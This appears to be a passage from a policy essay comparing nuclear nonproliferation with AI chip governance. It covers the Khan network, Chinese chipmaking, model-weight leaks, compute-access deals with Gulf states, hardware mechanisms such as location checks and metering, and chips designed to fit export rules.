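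Montgomery argues that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Iran and Libya inherited a difficult machine, often as used or broken parts. The shared design also gave intelligence agencies something to look for and helped the people who sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus. The argument is plausible for Libya but hard to prove for the other countries. Countries that built simpler machines may have had easier goals, and nobody knows how fast Pakistan or Iran would have progressed alone. RUSI points out that Iran has since developed at least ten centrifuge models.

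The two-year and six-year figures come from *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014). Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, studied the history of about 20 centrifuge programmes. He concludes that nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. The reason, he says in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), is that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" while countries' industrial skills have grown. He wants governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

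Kemp still sees one barrier, which is that a state has to know how to run a research programme. He says in MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because they didn't. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about biological weapons, based on the American and Soviet programmes and smaller ones, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Information and experts weren't enough, because success also depended on how managers organised the work and whether people could share what they knew. Secret programmes suffered most because secrecy restricts that sharing.

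### Can China copy a chip factory?

Chip manufacturing depends on tacit knowledge at least as much as enrichment does. Even TSMC struggled to reproduce its own methods abroad. In 2023 it delayed its first advanced factory in Arizona by about a year, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. TSMC had every document and could buy any machine it wanted, and a Chinese copier would often lack both advantages.

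The machines used to make advanced chips are even harder to build. Each centrifuge that Libya ordered had around 100 parts, while an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine has more than 100,000. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology appeared in 2019.

But Chinese companies have been hiring people who already have the experience. Liang Mong-song, who had worked for TSMC and Samsung, became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017 and led its development of more advanced chips. In early 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The US government has tried to restrict expertise as well as goods, and its October 2022 rule barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

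In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen. The machine generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip, and the team was struggling to match the precision of Western optics. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 is much sooner than some analysts expect, since they predict it will take ten years or more. The two forecasts may not conflict, though, because making a few chips is much easier than making millions at a reasonable cost.

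Ouagrham-Gormley's findings suggest that China differs from Khan's customers in two ways. China already has large chip companies with experienced managers, while Libya had no equivalent in nuclear engineering. Its engineers can mostly work in the open, because making chips is legal and the government supports it. The lithography project is more secretive, with at least one recruit reportedly working under a false name, and that secrecy may slow it down. The need for tacit knowledge will probably delay China's chipmakers but not stop them.

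Kemp's argument about static technology helps explain why that delay matters more for chips than for centrifuges. Centrifuges of the 1960s can still make bomb material, so a country that learns to build them doesn't need to match newer designs. Chips keep improving, and a factory that in 2032 can match today's best chips may still be several years behind. Controls on know-how therefore remain useful for keeping a lead.

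### Copying the finished model

Stealing model weights gets a thief closer to a usable product than stealing a centrifuge design, which is only the start of the work of making a bomb. The weights are the finished model, so running it takes suitable software and some competent engineers, but little of the know-how behind the training or the chips.

Some developers publish their weights deliberately, which is called open release, while others try to restrict access and fail. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Investigators can't seize leaked weights the way they can seize a ship's cargo, because nobody can find and delete every copy of a file.

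Copying undermines hardware controls in two ways. A country that can't buy enough chips for a large training run can still get a copy of a trained model and fine-tune it for its own purposes. Models can also spread from the countries that export controls target, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish strong models that anyone can download. A group of chip-exporting countries has no way to stop them from publishing.

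Defenders of chip controls reply that running a model for many users still takes chips. DeepSeek's published figures help test this. On one day in February 2025, it used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips to run its main models for all its users, producing 168 billion tokens (pieces of words). That is about 93 million tokens per chip, enough for around 50 conversations at once at the speed DeepSeek reported.

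The reply holds for a large operation. Running 5 million copies of such a model at once would take about 100,000 chips, and larger models would need more. Chip controls could limit how many AI workers a country has, and therefore how much those workers could speed up its research or economy.

By the same figures, chip controls might not stop small operations from running a stolen model. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 fit on one server with eight H200 chips. A hundred chips working as efficiently as DeepSeek's could produce about 9 billion tokens a day, roughly as much text as 7 million people writing 1,000 words each. A criminal group planning cyberattacks might need much less than that, and dealers in China were selling smuggled chips in lots of more than a hundred. Chip controls also wouldn't stop China from running a stolen model widely, since it has an estimated 2.8 million H100s, about 1,500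 times the number of chips DeepSeek's whole service used that day.

A stolen model will soon fall behind the best ones. That is somewhat reassuring for a country trying to keep a lead, but much less so if the model can already do something dangerous.

Companies have to protect a model's weights before they leak, much as Urenco should have protected its designs. Khan's case suggests starting with who has access and why, since he got in through a job. The size of the weights also helps, because large files take longer to copy. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At a limit of, for example, 10 million bits a second, a one-terabyte file would take about nine days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice.

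These protections don't apply to a developer that publishes its weights. A government worried about a few dangerous copies would have to restrict publication, but even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published models.

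## Could countries be offered computing instead of chips, as they were offered nuclear fuel?

Export controls and arrests make dangerous technology harder to get, but nuclear suppliers have also tried to reduce demand for it. A country that can count on imported fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant, which could also produce material for a bomb. The AI equivalent would be to let countries use computing power while someone else keeps the chips.

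### Fuel without the plant

Most of the 30 or so countries with power reactors already import enriched uranium, because an enrichment plant serving only a few reactors would cost much more. The special offers of fuel were for countries that might build a plant anyway.

Leasing goes further than other supply arrangements because the supplier also takes the fuel back after use. The Soviet Union took back fuel from reactors it had built in Eastern Europe and Finland. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr power plant, and Iran has to return the spent fuel after it has cooled for some years. A reactor of that size produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 25 significant quantities, so taking back the spent fuel matters as much as supplying fresh fuel.

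Iran accepted the fuel and went on enriching. It had some reason to distrust suppliers. Before its 1979 revolution, it bought a share in a French-led enrichment plant, but it never received any uranium from the plant. The United States had built a research reactor in Tehran and stopped supplying it with fuel after the revolution. When the reactor was running short of fuel in 2009, talks about a new supply failed. The next year Iran began enriching uranium to 20%, saying it needed the fuel for the reactor. The explanation was convenient, because enriching to 20% is most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium, but Iran could offer it only because nobody had supplied the fuel.

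Two reserves of low-enriched uranium now exist for buyers who fear a political cut-off. In 2010 Russia set aside 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, which the IAEA can call on for a country that has lost its supply. The IAEA owns the other reserve, 90 tonnes in the form of uranium hexafluoride at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, which is enough for about three yearly refuellings of a large reactor. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for a fuel bank in 2009, and The Diplomat (2019) describes the bank as a backstop for the commercial market. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave $150 million to set it up and run it for 20 years, according to AKIpress (2019).

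Nobody has yet asked for uranium from the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, according to the plant's staff in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank is a last resort, and reactor owners have been able to buy fuel as usual, so the lack of requests isn't a failure. But it is hard to name a country that dropped an enrichment plan because the bank existed.

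### The promise most states wouldn't make

The United States can't export reactors or their fuel without a cooperation agreement, which the president has to submit to Congress. Since 1978 American law has required the partner to get US consent before it enriches, reprocesses or passes on American material. The United States can also demand the material back if the partner tests a nuclear device. These consent rights don't stop a partner from enriching uranium from elsewhere in its own plant.

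In 2009 the UAE closed that gap by promising to have no enrichment or reprocessing on its territory. It now has four power reactors, built by a South Korean company, and buys its fuel abroad. American officials called the promise a gold standard, but few countries besides Taiwan have copied it. Vietnam agreed only to a non-binding statement that it intended to buy fuel on the market, and Jordan and Saudi Arabia resisted.

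Many of the states that refused offers of nuclear fuel did not want nuclear weapons. They had given them up partly in exchange for a treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy, and didn't want to make another concession to keep that right. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to countries that already had full-scale plants, which would have made the division between countries with and without such plants permanent. Some objectors, such as Brazil, had commercial plans of their own.

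The dispute spread to the fuel reserves. When the IAEA's board voted on the reserve at Angarsk in 2009, 23 members voted in favour and eight, including Argentina, Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa, voted against. A year later the board approved the agency's own fuel bank with no votes against, after supporters had made clear that every state kept the right to build plants. To get that agreement, they had to accept a bank that does not require its users to give up anything.

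### Three ways to offer computing

The most limited offer is access to a model through an interface. The customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights and chips stay with the developer. This is more like selling a country electricity than selling it reactor fuel. A second option is cloud computing, in which the customer rents chips by the hour and runs its own programs on them. A third is a large data centre in the customer's country, which may be owned by an American company or by a local firm under American conditions.

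| Offer | How fast the supplier can stop it | What the supplier sees | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | At the next refuelling, often a year or more away | Inspectors count the fuel | Fuel already delivered |
| Model through an interface | At once | Questions and answers, unless the contract keeps them private | The answers |
| Rented chips | At once | Number of chips, hours and power use, but usually not the program | Any model it trained and copied out |
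| American-owned data centre abroad | At once, unless the host seizes it | Much the same | The same, and perhaps the building |
| Chips sold to a local company | New deliveries only | Little after the sale | The chips |

Suppliers do cut off access. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by entities in China, wherever those companies were based. A nuclear supplier cannot cut a country off that quickly, because a reactor keeps running on the fuel already loaded.

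Renting out chips is the weak point of offering computing instead of chips, because a customer who trains a model on them can download the weights and keep them after the supplier ends the contract. This is like letting a visitor run an enrichment plant and take the product home. Giving customers access to a model only through an interface is safer in this respect, although they can collect many of its answers and use them to train their own model.

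The cloud company may also know very little about what its customer is computing. Customers want their data kept private, and some newer chips can encrypt a customer's work while it runs, so that even the data centre's staff can't see it. A cloud company that owns the building could install power sensors of the kind researchers have used to detect training, which would be much easier than getting foreign inspectors in. But customers would still have to accept the sensors, and they could move to a cloud company that had none.

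### The Gulf deals

The United States has made its largest offers in the Gulf. It used to block big sales there because it feared the chips would end up in China. In 2025 it let the UAE and Saudi Arabia buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE agreed in return to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

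In July 2026 the US government published detailed terms in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies can import the best chips without a licence, but everyone else in the country still needs one. The list includes eight American firms and two Emirati ones, G42 and its cloud division Core42. To keep their status, the two Emirati firms have to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

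Nobody seems to know what "become U.S. companies" means. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a clause. It might require only registering in an American state, or it might require selling a majority stake. The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium is part of a 30-year agreement that went before Congress, whereas its flagship AI company has chip access for less than nine months, under a rule that officials issued without public consultation.

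On 23 November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values the deal at tens of billions of dollars. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The WSJ reports that up to 200,000 of the chips will go to data centres in Qatar owned by American companies, and the rest to QAI, a state-owned company. If its 100,000 or more chips are at least as fast as H100s, QAI could do a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about a month.

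The UAE gave up a class of nuclear plant in 2009, but the explanation of the July 2026 rule includes no limit on the models that Emirati companies may train. It mainly covers who gets the chips and whether they might be diverted. American officials watch for diversion, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an export control officer in the country, but checking shipments tells them little about how the chips are used. The Gulf deals are therefore a good way to keep rich partners out of China's technology market, but they do little to limit who can build powerful AI.

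### Who is renting the chips?

American export law covered goods, software and know-how, and for years the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security didn't treat cloud computing as an export, so Chinese companies could rent the chips they couldn't buy. In January 2024 the department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any that trained large models, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

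On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS license remote access and punish violations, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. The research institute IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

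The licensing rule of November 2026 instead controls the chips inside foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule's limit of about 760 H100s for serving companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Data centres that were already serving such customers have from 19 November to 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose export privileges, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

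Sellers have to check who owns or controls a data centre's customers, and sometimes whom those customers work for. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the licence requirement also applies when a customer from a permitted country trains models for a Chinese company.

These checks establish who the customer is but hardly cover what it computes, except where a supplier claims the exemption for recommendation systems. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that work as a pool, so a Chinese company could perhaps stay under it by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. If it could train across them efficiently, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 14 months. Connecting the sites for one run might make them "linked", but the operators might never learn of the connection. The rule also appears to leave out chips rented inside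 the United States, because no chip leaves the country. The House bill would give BIS clearer power over those.

Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over earlier projects. BIS maintains that its older rules always required a licence where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre abroad, but the firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about those projects contestable.

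### The case for national computing

Remote computing appeals to suppliers because they can end it at any moment. The nuclear fuel reserves were meant to protect buyers against that kind of cutoff. A reactor owner who falls out with one enrichment company can try three other large ones. Buyers of AI chips have less choice. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) points out that no rival yet matches Nvidia's chips for training, and that the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval.

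American policy can also change within days. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. Three days later his administration approved the Qatar deal, two-thirds of which may go to data centres that American companies build overseas.

Governments that want their own computing capacity mostly cite security and independence as reasons. When Prime Minister Mark Carney announced plans for a Canadian "sovereign cloud" in September 2025, he said it would protect the country's security and strengthen its independence. In its January 2025 AI plan, the British government called for Britain to make AI as well as use it, and for a large increase in public computing capacity. European officials also worry about a 2018 American law that lets US authorities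 demand data that American cloud companies hold abroad. Hatz cites a related warning from Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) that a club of advanced states controlling the hardware could deepen global inequality. Critics also make this complaint about the nuclear regime.

Domestic data centres don't remove the dependence, since most of them run on American chips. They can also be attacked. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it couldn't restore data held only in one of its zones there. A customer using computers in another country would have been safer. Reuters reports that the UAE now intends to spread its planned 5-gigawatt campus over several sites and may put some of it underground.

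An international reserve of computing, modelled on the fuel bank, could reassure buyers without giving each of them a large stock of chips. It would be much harder to maintain, because idle chips lose value every year, while uranium hexafluoride can be stored for decades. At $30,000 each, the fuel bank's $150 million would buy 5,000 chips, with nothing left for a building or electricity, and the chips would need replacing about three times over the bank's 20 years. Governments could instead promise one another time in their existing data centres, but the US government would still decide whether most of those centres got new chips.

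## Can limits be built into the chips?

An exporter can attach conditions to a chip, but once the chip is abroad, the exporter relies on whoever owns it to follow them. Some researchers and legislators want engineers to build the conditions into the chip instead. This has two precedents in nuclear policy. Designers have planned plants to meet inspectors' needs, and reactor operators have switched to fuel that is much harder to turn into a bomb.

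### Planning a plant for its inspectors

The IAEA uses the term "safeguards by design" for planning a nuclear plant so that cameras, seals and measuring instruments fit from the start. An inspector may need a clear view of a doorway, a stretch of pipe with room for a detector, or a power supply that the operator can't switch off unnoticed. These cost little to include at the design stage, but adding them later can mean cutting into concrete or stopping production. In a reprocessing plant, the rooms where acid dissolves spent fuel soon become too radioactive for anyone to enter, so the instruments inside must be installed before the plant starts.

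Finland had to think about this unusually early because it plans to bury its spent fuel more than 400 metres underground at Olkiluoto. Once a copper canister is in the rock and the tunnel is filled, nobody can open the canister to check the fuel. Inspectors therefore have to measure the fuel before the canister is sealed, then track it on its way down. The IAEA, Euratom and the Finnish authorities worked out what equipment inspectors would need while the Finnish company was still designing and building the site.

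Most designers have less reason to cooperate. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked states for design information as soon as they decide to build a plant, whereas the older rule let it arrive as late as 180 days before the nuclear material, when the walls were already up. But no rule obliges the designer to change anything in response, and the designer bears the cost while the inspectors get most of the benefit. Many reactor companies also come from nuclear-armed states, where the IAEA inspects few plants, so they may not have to design for inspection until they export.

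The case for planning ahead is stronger for chips than for nuclear facilities, because nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip. Makers can still change its software, so the proposals that could be put in place soonest rely on that. But cameras and seals at nuclear facilities only help inspectors see what an operator does, while some chip proposals would also prevent the owner from using the chip in certain ways.

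### What a chip could report or refuse

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or server that reports on or limits how it is used. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware, including ordinary ones such as inspections and export licences, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". These are the main ones that involve the chip itself:

| Mechanism | What it would do | State of the technology |
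|---|---|---|
| Secure identity | Prove which chip is answering | Already in the H100 |
| Location check | Show roughly where the chip is | Software version feasible soon |
| Metering | Count the operations the chip performs | Simple counters exist; secure ones need research |
| Licence | Slow or stop the chip unless a regulator renews its permission | Needs research |
| Link limits | Allow fast connections only within a fixed group of chips | Speculative |

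Secure identity relies on a secret key that the maker fuses into each chip. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature against the maker's records. Because the number is new each time, replaying an earlier answer doesn't work. If inspectors had switched on the servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme and requested signatures, they would have found that the replicas couldn't produce them, however convincing their serial-number stickers were.

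Metering is harder, because the owner has the chip and a motive to falsify the count. The H100's existing counters are designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. James Petrie, an engineer who has designed several of these mechanisms, proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would disable a piece of essential circuitry when the allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but all of them would be exposed on the chip's surface.

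A licence could use the same blocks. Under one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expired would fall back to 1% of its speed. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Government control of the licences would trouble buyers more, because a government could stop another country's data centres within days. A supplier of reactor fuel couldn't shut down a customer's reactors that quickly.

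Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as secure metering and off-switches, are the least ready. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, other countries may be making good chips without the mechanisms.

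He also argues that the chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering shows. Nuclear seals work this way. Anyone can cut one, but the inspector will notice on the next visit. This standard makes sense for declared chips in a data centre that inspectors visit, but it does little about smuggled chips, which inspectors may never see again.

### Checking a location by the speed of light

A location check could be ready much sooner than a secure meter. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets a signed answer back within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. An answer from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds, and a smuggler could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

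The method can confirm that a chip is near a trusted server but can't prove that it is far away, since a slow answer may only mean a slow network. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, but that would give officials a reason to look for it. A smuggler could also extract the chip's secret key and put it on a computer in Singapore, but that would take difficult laboratory work on every chip. Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne, which estimated that several dozen trusted servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

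### Would a rival trust the lock?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions, and to American experts who had said the technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its head of security wrote the next week that building in kill switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile states.

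The complaint suited Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the regulator published no evidence. But the worry had some basis, since the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced that May, would require such security features. An inspected state accepts the IAEA's seals partly because the agency isn't a rival government and the seal can't shut down the plant. A tracking function that an American company installs at its government's request offers neither assurance.

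Aarne and Petrie (2025) take up this problem in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which the British government research funding agency ARIA commissioned. The design puts a separate guarantee processor next to the AI chip, in a sealed casing that destroys its secret keys if someone opens it. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can count operations, keep records that others can verify, or block forbidden work. The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules can change after the chip leaves the factory.

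Aarne and Petrie don't think rival states would trust a commercial design for long. Companies rush their chips to market, and a government might suspect a weakness that a reviewer can't spot. American intelligence agencies have been suspected of hiding such weaknesses in two encryption standards. The rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Or each side could build its own processor, with both installed on every device, and the chip would lock if their results differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that raising the extra cost from, for example, 5% to 10% of the chip's price would be bearable. At Nvidia's current sales, 5% is more than $20 billion a year, over a hundred times the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards.

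Their plan also needs staff from each side to watch production in the factories, and independent laboratories to take apart perhaps one finished device in every 1,000. If someone slipped in 1,000 sabotaged devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. For 100 devices it would be under 10%. This sampling may be good enough against a secret training run, which takes thousands of chips, and the plan has other safeguards too. It is weaker against theft because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a thief may need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model's weights.

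### The Chip Security Act

The bill in Congress is much more modest than any of this. It would make chipmakers verify where their advanced chips are and tell the government if they suspect chips have reached a forbidden user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031.

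Reports differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists location verification among the bill's main provisions. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version the House committee approved in March doesn't require companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and lets the commerce secretary waive some rules. Both may be right, because a company could verify a chip's location without changing the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip would all count as verification.

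A company could therefore comply using methods that smugglers have allegedly already fooled. Signals are the hardest of the three to cheat, and a Washington research centre found in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Even then, officials would learn where a diverted chip was but could not switch it off. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to check its licence before it connects.

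In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm his account. The company's public position then changed. On 30 November, as it faced hearings over suspected diversion through its customer Megaspeed, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming a chip's identity and location.

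Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers just over 100,000 chips, about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had sold by late 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that no company alone can stop smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" for the diversion, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. That is a fair description of the trade, but it also supports putting the check in the chip, which stays the same however many times someone resells it.

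By 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act. But two days later, Newsroom America described the Act as still under consideration. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

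### Reactors that gave up bomb-grade fuel

Research reactors make neutrons for experiments, testing materials and producing medical isotopes. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had supplied many of them with highly enriched uranium, often to universities with little security. In 1978 the US Department of Energy started a programme, based at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, to convert these reactors to fuel enriched to below 20%.

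The difficulty was fitting enough uranium into the fuel. A reactor core needs a certain amount of uranium-235 in a small volume. At 93% enrichment, nearly all the uranium in a fuel plate is uranium-235, but at 19.75% less than a fifth is. To keep the same amount of uranium-235, the plate has to hold 4.7 times as much uranium (93 ÷ 19.75). The older fuel, made of particles of a uranium compound spread through aluminium, couldn't hold that much.

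Argonne and its partners developed a denser compound, uranium silicide, which American regulators approved in 1988. It holds 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. When that uranium is enriched to 19.75%, it includes 0.95 grams of uranium-235, about as much as bomb-grade fuel with 1 gram of uranium per cubic centimetre. Many research reactors used bomb-grade fuel no denser than that, so they could switch to silicide and keep their core design. They usually lost some neutrons, often around a tenth, because uranium-238 absorbs them.

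The United States also gave operators reasons to switch. A 1992 law allowed exports of highly enriched fuel only to operators who agreed to convert once a suitable replacement existed, and from 1996 the United States took back used American fuel from abroad. By the early 2020s about 70 reactors had converted and roughly 30 more had closed. Nearly all research reactors built since 1980 started with low-enriched fuel.

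Some operators kept using highly enriched fuel, mostly those with the most powerful reactors. A German reactor near Munich, FRM II, opened in 2004 with 93% enriched fuel despite American objections. Its densest fuel contains 3 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, so a version enriched below 20% would need about 14 grams, three times what silicide can hold. A solid alloy of uranium and molybdenum holds about 15 grams, but engineers have spent more than two decades learning to manufacture it reliably. The operators of several powerful American reactors, including those at MIT and the University of Missouri, are waiting for it too. Russia helped convert reactors it had supplied to other countries but converted very few at home, and it has since started up a new reactor, PIK, on highly enriched fuel.

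### Chips made to fit the rules

Nvidia similarly reduced one property of its chips so it could export them to China, but it was trying to keep as much performance as the rules allowed, while Argonne was trying to remove the danger.

| Chip | The limit it met | What it could still do | How Washington answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Links between chips below 600 gigabytes a second | Arithmetic at full speed | New rule in October 2023 |
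| H20 | Arithmetic speed | Read its memory faster than an H100 | Licence required from April 2025 |
| H200 | None; Nvidia sells the same chip elsewhere | Everything | Sales allowed case by case from January 2026 |

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data, because large training runs need both. Nvidia cut the H100's links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and called the result the H800. DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, and reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models of 2024. DeepSeek's engineers got around the slow links by programming part of each chip to manage the traffic and by designing the model to need less of it.

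In October 2023 American officials dropped link speed from their test. They counted arithmetic speed instead, and also arithmetic speed per square millimetre so that a maker couldn't get around the rule with many small chips. The H20 scored 2,368 for total processing performance, just below a limit of 2,400 and far below the H100's 15,800, which made it a poor chip for training. But a chip running a finished model has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 could read 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.4 for the H100, and it was good at running finished models. The April 2025 restriction covered chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

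In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration agreed to allow sales of the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue. That December it agreed to sales of the H200 for a 25% share, which the president announced on social media, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The H200 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20 and has faster memory.

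Officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If most were H200s, they would have added close to a third to China's estimated computing power. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted the shipments. A revised bill in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

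### Is there a chip equivalent of low-enriched fuel?

Reactor conversion worked because scientists could do nearly all of their research with the safer fuel. A reactor's output depends mainly on how much uranium-235 is in the core, while a bomb needs the uranium-235 to be concentrated. Engineers could therefore dilute the uranium-235 and make up for it with denser fuel. The converted core contains at least as much uranium-235 as before, but anyone who steals it needs an enrichment plant to make good bomb material. Because this protection comes from the fuel itself, it doesn't depend on the owner's intentions or on inspections.

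Chips allow no such separation. Harmless and dangerous models use the same arithmetic operations, so a slower chip is worse for both. Buyers can also make up for slower chips by using more of them. About seven H20s do as much arithmetic as one H100, though they cost more and lose more time to communication. The reactor operators gave up perhaps a tenth of their neutrons, while a buyer of the H20 gave up 85% of the arithmetic speed and could still run a powerful model.

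Link speed is the most promising basis for separating the largest training runs from most other uses, because those runs spread each step over thousands of chips, while most other customers need only a few chips working closely together. Ansari describes a proposal to let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group and at less than 1 gigabyte a second outside it, hundreds of times slower than the H800's links. A cloud company could still use groups of about eight chips to answer customers' questions.

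But he found no published analysis of what limit would prevent the most advanced training without affecting ordinary scientific computing. Weather forecasting and simulations also use thousands of connected chips. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but DeepSeek's success with the H800 suggests that slow links may not restrict training for long. A link limit also wouldn't stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists.

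A secure meter would come closer if it let each customer do any kind of work up to a set number of operations on one model. Most customers would never reach the limit, just as most research reactors never needed the densest fuel. Those who did would be the leading developers, who have the most money at stake and, like the operators in Munich, can't do their work with the safer version. Regulators would have to decide case by case whether to license them. To do that, they would need to know what the model can do, which a meter doesn't measure.
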